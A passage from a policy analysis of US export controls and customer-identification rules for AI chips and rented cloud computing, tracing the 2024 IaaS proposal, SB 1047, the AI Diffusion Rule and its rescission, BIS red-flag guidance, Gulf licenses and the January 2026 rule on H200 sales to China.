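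Elsewhere the comparison slightly favors the cloud. The EAR apply to later reexports and in-country transfers of chips, so the difficulty with chips is more enforcement than legal reach, and Heim and Egan note that the government can punish violations it detects. The entries for cloud access mostly describe what providers could do if the law required it and they cooperated. This is realistic for Microsoft or Amazon, which are subject to US law, but less so for an independent data center in Malaysia. Heim and Egan recognized that strict rules might send customers to foreign providers or lead American companies to transfer data centers to foreign owners. They therefore recommended working with other governments on common rules, with the threat of withholding chips as a fallback.

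### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department was already working on customer checks for a different reason. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to new servers before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to identify their foreign customers. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers, and providers would have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

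On 29 January 2024, Commerce published one proposed rule covering both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Although BIS issued the proposal, it was not an export control. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) points out that it would have gone into a separate set of regulations. The proposal's authority came largely from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a national emergency. Commerce could therefore regulate computing rentals without deciding whether they were exports.

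**Who had to collect what.** Every American IaaS provider would have needed a written customer identification program. There was no minimum size, so the rule would have covered a free trial of a small virtual server as well as a cluster of AI chips. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider had to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
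- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the names of beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership

Providers also had to record the internet addresses from which customers used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

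The provider would first have to work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were Americans. If they were, the rest of the rule would not apply. Otherwise, the provider would have to verify their identities, through documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Each provider could design procedures to suit its size and risks, but they would have to cover when to refuse an account, what a customer could do before being verified, and when to close an account if verification failed. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, compared with five years under the EAR.

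**Resellers.** If a company in Singapore had bought capacity from an American cloud company and resold it, the American company would have had to make sure that the reseller ran a similar program to identify its own customers. It would also have had to give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If it knew that the reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

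Providers would have had to certify to Commerce every year that they had reviewed and updated their programs, list their foreign resellers, and state how many foreign customers remained unverified and what they intended to do about them. Commerce could then have decided which companies to inspect more closely. A company with a good program for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from most of the identification requirements, but not from the reports on AI training.

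A provider had 15 days to report a transaction once it knew that a foreign customer was, or might be, training a large enough model that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce would set the technical threshold separately. The report had to identify the customer, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the EAR. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of computing credits, and must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. The provider only had to report, so the customer could still finish training.

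The Commerce Secretary could prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for a particular foreigner, or for foreigners in a particular country, after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity or a significant number of people involved in it. Training a large model was not a sufficient reason. A restriction could last for a year and be renewed, but providers would have had at least 180 days before they had to act. That seems slow for a rule meant to stop hackers who, according to Commerce, quickly move to replacement servers.

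Violations could bring civil penalties of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could result in up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal would not have covered the Malaysian operator, a foreign company renting out its own servers. Commerce had also agreed with commenters that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider should not count as an American provider. Officials would have learned more about Chinese customers of American clouds, but those customers could have switched to providers the proposal did not cover.

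### Objections and what became of the proposal

In September 2021, the Commerce Department invited comments on the first executive order and received 21. The comments include many of the main objections, which the department answered in its 2024 proposal.

Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. Commerce estimated the total at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The low figure is based on 20 companies each opening 100 affected accounts a year. That seems far too few accounts per company, since Commerce also says that four large providers dominate the market. The high figure includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. Neither figure includes foreign resellers' costs of running their own programs.

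Heim and Egan had a better argument on cost for their own scheme, which would affect only the few customers above a threshold of 10^26 operations, all of whom could afford some paperwork. Financial companies in the United States and Canada, by contrast, spent an estimated $56.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, partly because their rules affect every customer. Commerce's proposal applied identity checks to every foreign account, so the same argument did not support it. Heim and Egan had suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for every customer and full checks above the threshold.

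Some commenters wanted assurance that the rule would be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce replied that the information was either not protected or covered by exemptions, and proposed to limit access to employees who needed it. Heim and Egan pointed out that their threshold depended on billing data that providers already had. Relying on billing data addresses concerns about customers' models and data better than concerns about owners' home addresses, which their scheme would also have collected.

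Others warned that foreign customers would leave for companies outside the United States. Commerce promised to consider the competitive harm before cutting off a country or customer, but that does not address customers who leave because of the identity checks themselves. Heim and Egan thought few would leave at first, because data protection laws and the advantages of a nearby data center limit customers' choices. They worried more about the long term if the United States acted alone.

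Some commenters argued that identity checks would be ineffective because hackers knew how to avoid them. They were probably right about hackers, who need only a small server and a convincing false name. A customer spending $350 million on tens of thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with the provider and is much harder to overlook. Such a customer could still use a front company, so Heim and Egan wanted providers to ask who a customer's beneficial owners were. To catch customers that split their work among providers, they suggested that providers compare customer lists using a technique that reveals only the names they have in common. Providers would need legal guidance first, because antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

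The reports on AI training caused a further disagreement. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group representing companies that build and run the internet's infrastructure, argued that providers should be able to rely on a customer's certification when deciding whether they had to report a training run. The request was understandable because providers often cannot see what a customer is running, but it would have made the reports depend on customers' honesty. Silicon Graphics had relied on a similar assurance when it sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory for "environmental science".

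Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce did not finalize the rule before President Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the sections on resellers and AI training. His 2021 order could still support the basic identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the latest clear record of the proposal's status. Its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized, with text collected in March 2025. A proposed rule creates no duties, so the customer checks that began in November 2026 had to come from the EAR.

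### California's SB 1047

California came closer to adopting customer checks for AI computing. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about the safety of very large AI models. One section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines linked by fast connections and with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

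The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator had to find out the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing again. It also had to record the internet addresses the customer used, keep records of its own compliance for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It had to be able to promptly shut down any computing the customer was using to train or run models.

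California's bill applied these checks to American customers as well as foreign ones, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a company in San Francisco had trained it. The federal proposal exempted an account once the provider had established that everyone behind it was American. In this respect California's bill was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme.

The definition of a cluster was narrow. On the performance figures that BIS uses for TPP, a cluster would have needed about 50,500 H100s working on 8-bit numbers to reach 10^20 operations per second. The cluster of roughly 48,700 chips in Heim and Egan's example could have trained a covered model in 60 days and still been slightly too small to trigger the customer checks.

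Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

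## Conditions for approved data centers, 2024 to May 2025

By October 2024, California's bill had failed and Commerce's proposal was still a draft, but BIS already controlled exports of the chips that cloud companies needed. That month, it began letting data centers abroad apply once to become approved buyers. Exporters could then ship to an approved data center without a separate license for each order. In return, the data center accepted conditions on its security, customers and records.

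Approving the buyer saves work for both sides. A large data center may order servers every few months from several suppliers, and ordinary licensing would require officials to assess the same buyer each time. Approval also gives the government some control after the chips arrive, because an operator that breaks its promises can lose access to future shipments.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

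BIS had run a Validated End User (VEU) program for companies in China and India since 2007, which covered sites such as Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an. It published the rules for a data center version on 2 October 2024 (Federal Register 2024). Data centers could apply if they were in a country where BIS required a license for advanced chips, unless that country was in Country Group D:5. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were eligible, but those in Malaysia were not.

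An applicant had to disclose much more than an ordinary buyer does in an end-user statement:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments, militaries or companies on the Entity List
- its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from naming them
- its physical security and cybersecurity plans, including how it controlled access by employees and cloud customers
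- how much computing power each intended use required
- how it would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain

Someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement on its letterhead. The signer acknowledged that the EAR prohibited diversion and promised to follow the end-use restrictions, keep records and allow US officials to inspect the site.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application. They considered the company's compliance record and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power, as well as the host country's export controls. The host government also had to give the US government assurances about the technology, so a well-run company could fail to win approval if its host government did not provide them.

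BIS would set the conditions in an approval letter. The examples BIS gave included keeping out anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, and not providing computing power above certain thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". BIS did not specify the thresholds. The second example limits remote use, and such limits had been rare since the supercomputer safeguard plans.

An approved data center had to report twice a year on its inventory of controlled items, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were, and what they used that power for. Inspectors could check the records on site. The data center could not pass chips to another company, even in the same country, without separate permission. It also had to report any important change to the information in its application, such as a new owner.

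BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. Rejected applicants could still seek ordinary licenses. BIS expected the program to attract ten applications and used its standard estimate of 29.4 minutes for each, which seems much too low for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan. It isn't clear that BIS ever approved a data center under the program.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

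Six months before the program began, Microsoft agreed to somewhat similar conditions with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's national security adviser chaired G42, and American officials worried about the company's links to Chinese companies such as Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

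Microsoft and G42 called their security terms an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it was a contract between the two companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments and gave assurances to both. They have described it as a binding commitment to follow rules and good practice on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

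Neither company has published the full text, so outsiders can't tell which customers G42 must refuse or what evidence Microsoft can demand. Arbitration in London would avoid relying on Emirati courts, but Microsoft would apparently have to bring the claim itself, against a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion.

The US government had more direct influence because the UAE needed licenses for advanced chips. In December 2024, press reports said that BIS had licensed chips for a data center that Microsoft operated there, provided that Microsoft kept out people working for organizations headquartered in China. According to Mondaq, licenses for the Middle East usually prohibited physical and virtual access by companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS was therefore already restricting remote access in individual licenses, even though it did not treat renting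 out computing power as an export.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world but relaxed it for most buyers. It divided countries into three groups.

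| Group | Countries | Rules for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No license if the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent were also in this group and it signed a certification |
| Middle | All countries not in the other groups, such as Malaysia, India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A license, usually granted until the country reached its cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved buyers |
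| Restricted | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China and Russia | A license, usually refused |

First-group buyers had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not let companies from outside the group rent enough computing power to train certain advanced models. This was an early end-use promise about rented computing. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. The rule also required a license to export the weights, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere.

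Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS could double the cap if the country's government gave satisfactory security assurances. Once licensed sales reached the cap, BIS would refuse further applications.

Small buyers could avoid this process. Any company outside the restricted group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, enough for 1,699 H100s. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers were within the limit. The limit applied to the whole corporate group, so a parent company could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments under this exception above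 a threshold of 3.2 million TPP, or about 202 H100s.

At the 40% utilization that Heim and Egan assumed, 1,699 H100s would take 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations. The allowance was therefore fairly safe if BIS was mainly concerned about the training of the most advanced models. The November 2026 rule's threshold is less than half as high.

### Universal and national approval

The Diffusion Rule divided the data center program into two kinds of approval. Under one of them, a company from the first group could become a universal validated end user and build data centers in any country outside the restricted group. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

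An approved American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep 500,000 in the United States and could install up to 70,000 in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's entire cap, which did not apply to approved companies.

A company from the middle group could become a national validated end user but needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its allocation in each country rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts the 2027 allocation at about 320,000 advanced chips. BIS intended the allocations to keep these companies about 12 months behind the largest clusters used to train AI models.

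Under both kinds of approval, data centers had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for sensitive cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to vet staff for past work with restricted-country governments or listed companies, track chips in transit, and report any loss within 30 days. National applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips remained in the approved country.

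The rule required less information about customers than the October program had. Operators with universal approval no longer had to submit a customer list. Those with national approval still had to submit one twice a year, but the standard report no longer covered how each customer used the computing power. BIS was gathering more information about where chips were located and less about their remote users, although operators did have to keep usage logs.

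### A Malaysian operator's choice

Suppose that in early 2025 the Malaysian data center operator from the earlier example wanted 20,000 H100s by the end of 2026, with an aggregate TPP of 316.64 million. If it relied on the small-order allowance, it could buy 1,699 chips a year, or 3,398 over the two years.

The operator could also apply for an ordinary license. BIS would probably approve the application while Malaysia was below its cap, but this order would use 40% of the cap, and the operator would be competing for that room with every other unapproved buyer in the country. It would also need a firm purchase order, and the license would generally last only a year.

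National approval would remove the competition for room under the country's cap, because an approved company's chips stop counting toward it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Even the first quarter's allocation of 633 million TPP was twice what the operator wanted. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) notes that one approved company could eventually receive more than six times the computing power allowed under its entire country's cap.

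To qualify, the operator would have to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies and follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology. It could have no ties to military end users. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that this term is not limited to those in embargoed countries, so a joint research project with Malaysia's own armed forces might be a problem. The American and Malaysian governments would also have to reach an arrangement, and the operator could do little to influence that.

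The operator might not have had to give up its Chinese customer. The standard conditions prohibited approved users from training the most advanced closed models for companies outside the first group, and from supporting Chinese military or intelligence bodies. They did not prohibit renting out computing power to run finished models or to train smaller ones. Unless BIS added stricter terms for a particular data center, a Chinese company could have kept using a considerable amount of the operator's computing power.

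The training limit would also have affected other customers. Without BIS's permission, the operator could not have trained one of these models in Malaysia even for an American company. The limit on chips could not have prevented such training, because a national user's allocation in early 2026 would have been about 120,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% utilization. BIS would have had to rely on the operator to monitor what its customers were training.

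Approval was hardly worth the effort for an operator that wanted only a few thousand chips. An operator that wanted 20,000 had good reason to apply for a license immediately, while the cap had room, and to seek approval at the same time. Being refused approval would not have prevented it from getting a license. But if it earned most of its income by training large models for Chinese companies, it would have had to find new customers or stay small.

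### Arguments over the rule

BIS's first argument for a worldwide license requirement was that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where most sales needed no license. If the seller didn't notice the buyer's Chinese parent, BIS might never learn of the sale. Under the requirement, officials would see where large numbers of chips were going and who wanted them.

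BIS also argued that both the country and the size of a cluster mattered, since a large enough cluster anywhere could train a dangerous model, and thieves could then steal the weights. The rule therefore rewarded companies that improved their security and governments that cooperated. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added, as an industrial aim, that the United States should not "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

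The argument about visibility was strong, since BIS had learned very little from ordinary paperwork about sales like the Malaysian one. But it supports licenses or notifications better than country caps, because BIS could have collected the same information without limiting how many chips Poland could buy. The caps made sense only if large clusters in friendly countries were themselves a risk, or if the US government needed leverage in negotiations.

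Nvidia objected in January 2025 that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reports that chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months and warned that tight limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers. The risk of losing customers this way was probably greater in the long run than in 2025, when Chinese chip makers were still struggling to supply their own market. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, some observers thought the rule would mostly redirect sales to approved companies instead of reducing them. That would do little to help a smaller cloud company in the middle group, which would have to compete with American companies that had much larger allowances.

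Allied governments disliked the ranking of countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group. Poland, Portugal and Austria were among those left out, even though goods normally move freely within the EU. The European Commission responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The objection was sound because the rule treated close allies much like countries with far weaker export controls. Excluded allies could have negotiated a higher cap, but even if it were doubled, they would still have had a limit, while Germany, in the first group, had none.

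### Dropped in May 2025, rescinded in November 2026

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries placed in a second tier. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

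The older license requirements still applied to China, most of the Middle East and Chinese companies elsewhere. On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning about the use of chips to train AI models for such companies. Mondaq cited press reports that the administration was negotiating with governments one at a time, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The country caps and the worldwide license requirement were therefore never tested. The main security conditions, which were not due to apply until January 2026, were not tested either. Companies could use the new license exceptions and apply for approval from the start, but most had little reason to do so before the worldwide requirement began. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set up a public dashboard to track each country's use of its cap, and last updated it on 15 January 2025. BIS and exporters did have experience with individual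 licenses that restricted access, such as those for the Middle East.

Rescinding the rule took another 18 months. Until then, the regulations still required a license to export H100s to Malaysia, so anyone who exported them without one was relying on BIS's announcement. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO found the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule did count as a rule. BIS had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

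BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda had described the rule as a project to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined replacement. The conditions for approved data centers were still in the regulations in late August, as a copy on CustomsMobile shows. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and began to regulate rented computing directly that same month.

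## Warnings and case-by-case licenses, May 2025 to autumn 2026

On 13 May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and published three documents on what it still expected of companies. They were a warning against using Huawei's AI chips, a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies, and guidance on spotting buyers who might divert chips. Over the next 18 months, a supplier could usually ship to Malaysia without a license, so these documents were the supplier's most specific instructions on which customers to question. Suppliers to the Gulf and China still needed licenses, and BIS attached customer duties to those licenses.

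### Training models for Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) updates the agency's earlier advisory opinions. BIS did not retract its view that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR. It relied on the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 and listed three activities that might need a license:

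- supplying advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign IaaS provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country
- changing the user or use of chips that a provider already has, while knowing that the new use is such training
- for Americans, providing any support or service that they know may assist such training

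The license requirement also applies only if the company knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a model for a Chinese company does not by itself require a license, but according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it creates a red flag, so the supplier has to find out more before going ahead.

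Suppose the Malaysian operator orders another hundred servers in June 2025, and the supplier knows that a Chinese company trains models there. If the model predicts which products shoppers will click on, a credible explanation probably resolves the red flag. If the Chinese company has a contract to supply the model to a military intelligence agency, the supplier needs a license. A general-purpose language model is harder to judge, because even its developer may not know everyone who will use it. BIS worried about the "potential" of AI training to support weapons and intelligence work. Nearly any capable model has that potential, but a supplier will rarely know that a model is actually used for such work.

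It was also unclear when renting existing servers to a new customer would change their "end user". WilmerHale later wrote that the law on this kind of indirect access had been "less settled" before November 2026. BIS defined training as feeding a model large amounts of data and using optimization algorithms to improve it, which leaves out running a finished model.

BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had not violated the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) points out that companies could therefore be listed even if they lacked the knowledge needed for a violation. Listing may well have been the more serious threat to a data center, since suppliers generally need a license to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR.

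The older license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied, whatever the chips were for. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had confused companies about it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Red flags and recommended checks

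The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags to those already in the EAR:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer did receive them before then, but its purchases have since grown significantly.
- The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person would use.
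- The company has little or no presence online, or the English and non-English versions of its website differ suspiciously.
- The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The consignee is a business, such as a freight forwarder or mail center, that would not normally need many AI chips.
- The customer has the same address as a company on a US government screening list, or a similar one.
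- The reported end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
- The purchaser is in a country where advanced chips already need a license.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- The customer rents out computing power and cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

A growing cloud company would find it hard to avoid both red flags about past purchases. A company that first bought AI chips in 2023 has one, and an early buyer that expanded has the other. Suppliers therefore needed to ask some questions about most large orders.

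The red flag about cloud users was a bigger change because, after May 2025, an operator's failure to answer questions about its customers counted as a warning sign. Previously, a supplier that knew nothing about those customers could conclude that its file contained no red flags.

BIS recommended seven checks, mainly for new customers and IaaS providers outside the countries that traditionally partner with the United States on export controls. The supplier should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer which destinations need a license and get a signed end-user certification. The data center should confirm in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS considered it best practice to verify this with a site visit or an independent auditor.

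The last check is whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS wanted extra scrutiny of these sites because they could give Chinese companies enough chips to train large models. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts will run roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. The November 2026 rule begins to apply at less than a tenth of that number of chips. Power capacity is practical to ask about because an operator has to arrange it before the chips arrive, but it is not evidence about the operator's customers.

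The guidance also suggests what a customer's signed statement could contain. The customer would give the addresses of its headquarters and the installation site, and say whether it planned to use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent them out. An IaaS provider would attest that it was not giving restricted-country companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. Every customer would promise to follow the EAR and pass the requirements on to its own customers.

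The suggested attestation is narrower than the red flag about cloud users. An operator that only runs a Chinese retailer's finished chatbot can truthfully sign the attestation even though it cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. Its supplier would then have both a signed attestation and a red flag on file for the same customer.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that companies in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that each side instead promise to share the accurate information the other needs to comply with its own laws. This might work for an honest customer, though the firm admits that it makes the contract less certain.

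### The legal force of guidance

None of these documents was a regulation, and BIS told companies that its suggested paperwork was not meant to replace their existing certifications. A supplier does not violate the EAR just by not asking a data center for an attestation. However, Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the documents give exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement.

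That is too strong if it means that a general warning gives every supplier information about every customer, because the EAR defines knowledge in terms of particular circumstances, such as who will use a shipment. Another law firm's article on Mondaq more convincingly treats the new red flags like the old ones, so that ignoring one may be evidence of knowledge. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) adds that BIS could treat a failure to update company policies as an aggravating factor in a later case.

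BIS soon relied on the broad definition of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $140 million to settle civil and criminal cases over chip-design technology sent to listed Chinese organizations. Morgan Lewis describes the penalty as the first of its kind to be based on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability.

### Licenses for Gulf buyers

In the Gulf, BIS could make its conditions binding through licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

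The public knows little about the terms beyond that phrase. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were still open when Commerce announced the approvals. Outsiders do not know which cloud customers the companies must refuse, what they must report, whether American inspectors can visit, or what happens if they break the terms.

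The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators could invest with more certainty. It also called for common standards for physical security, cybersecurity and keeping technology out of restricted countries. Some security details should probably stay secret, but that is a weak reason to withhold the rules on customers. A company that hopes to buy chips can't prepare the right records without knowing what BIS will ask for.

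Morgan Lewis cites the Gulf approvals as evidence that many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks were kept in individual deals. That may be right, but the published wording is too vague to confirm it.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE to a more favored country group, allowing the UAE government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a license. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight approved American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Emirati company G42 and its cloud company, Core42. Other Emirati companies can apply for an advisory opinion, and BIS will consider their ability to comply and their track record.

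G42 and Core42 received approval for only 270 days. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice.

Baker McKenzie explains that a license is still required unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved. If G42's cloud customers count as end users, most of them would need approval too. According to Holland & Knight, BIS kept an exception for preapproved companies in its November 2026 rule and abolished the 2024 approval program for data centers.

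### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny license applications for such sales. Its rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review if the exporter meets a long list of conditions, which are public, unlike the Gulf terms.

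A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster memory. It qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

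Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for reexports from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to Shanghai, but would face a presumption of denial if it wanted to install them in Kuala Lumpur.

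Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on the way to China. This lets the US government charge for them. Pillsbury reports that the president's announcement included a 25% fee, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports a 25% tariff on H200s imported for onward shipment.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The rule's introduction counts units, while the regulation itself counts aggregate total processing performance (TPP). For a single model of chip, the two methods give the same limit. If American users have received a million H200s, the limit for China and Macau is 500,000.

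The exporter must supply the sales figures and certify, with data, that the exports will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or take manufacturing capacity away from American users. These conditions protect American buyers but do not help identify users in China.

**Testing.** The exporter must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any changes since launch. An independent laboratory then reviews every shipment, though it can choose a sample to test instead of testing every chip. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No restricted-country company may control it. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time, and the exporter must then name another before using case-by-case review again.

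A press release on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires the lab to confirm only technical capabilities and functions.

**The buyer and its remote customers.** The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses or users, and that no prohibited party will take part in the sale or get remote access
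- obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing such access, and send it to BIS
- list the intended IaaS customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there
- describe the buyer's physical security
- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will keep prohibited parties from using the chips or models trained on them, and will restrict transfers of those models' weights

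The customer list is practical for a company that trains its own models and rents spare capacity to a few partners, but less so for a large Chinese public cloud, whose many customers in China change all the time. The rule requires the exporter to list "any intended" remote users but sets no schedule for updating the list.

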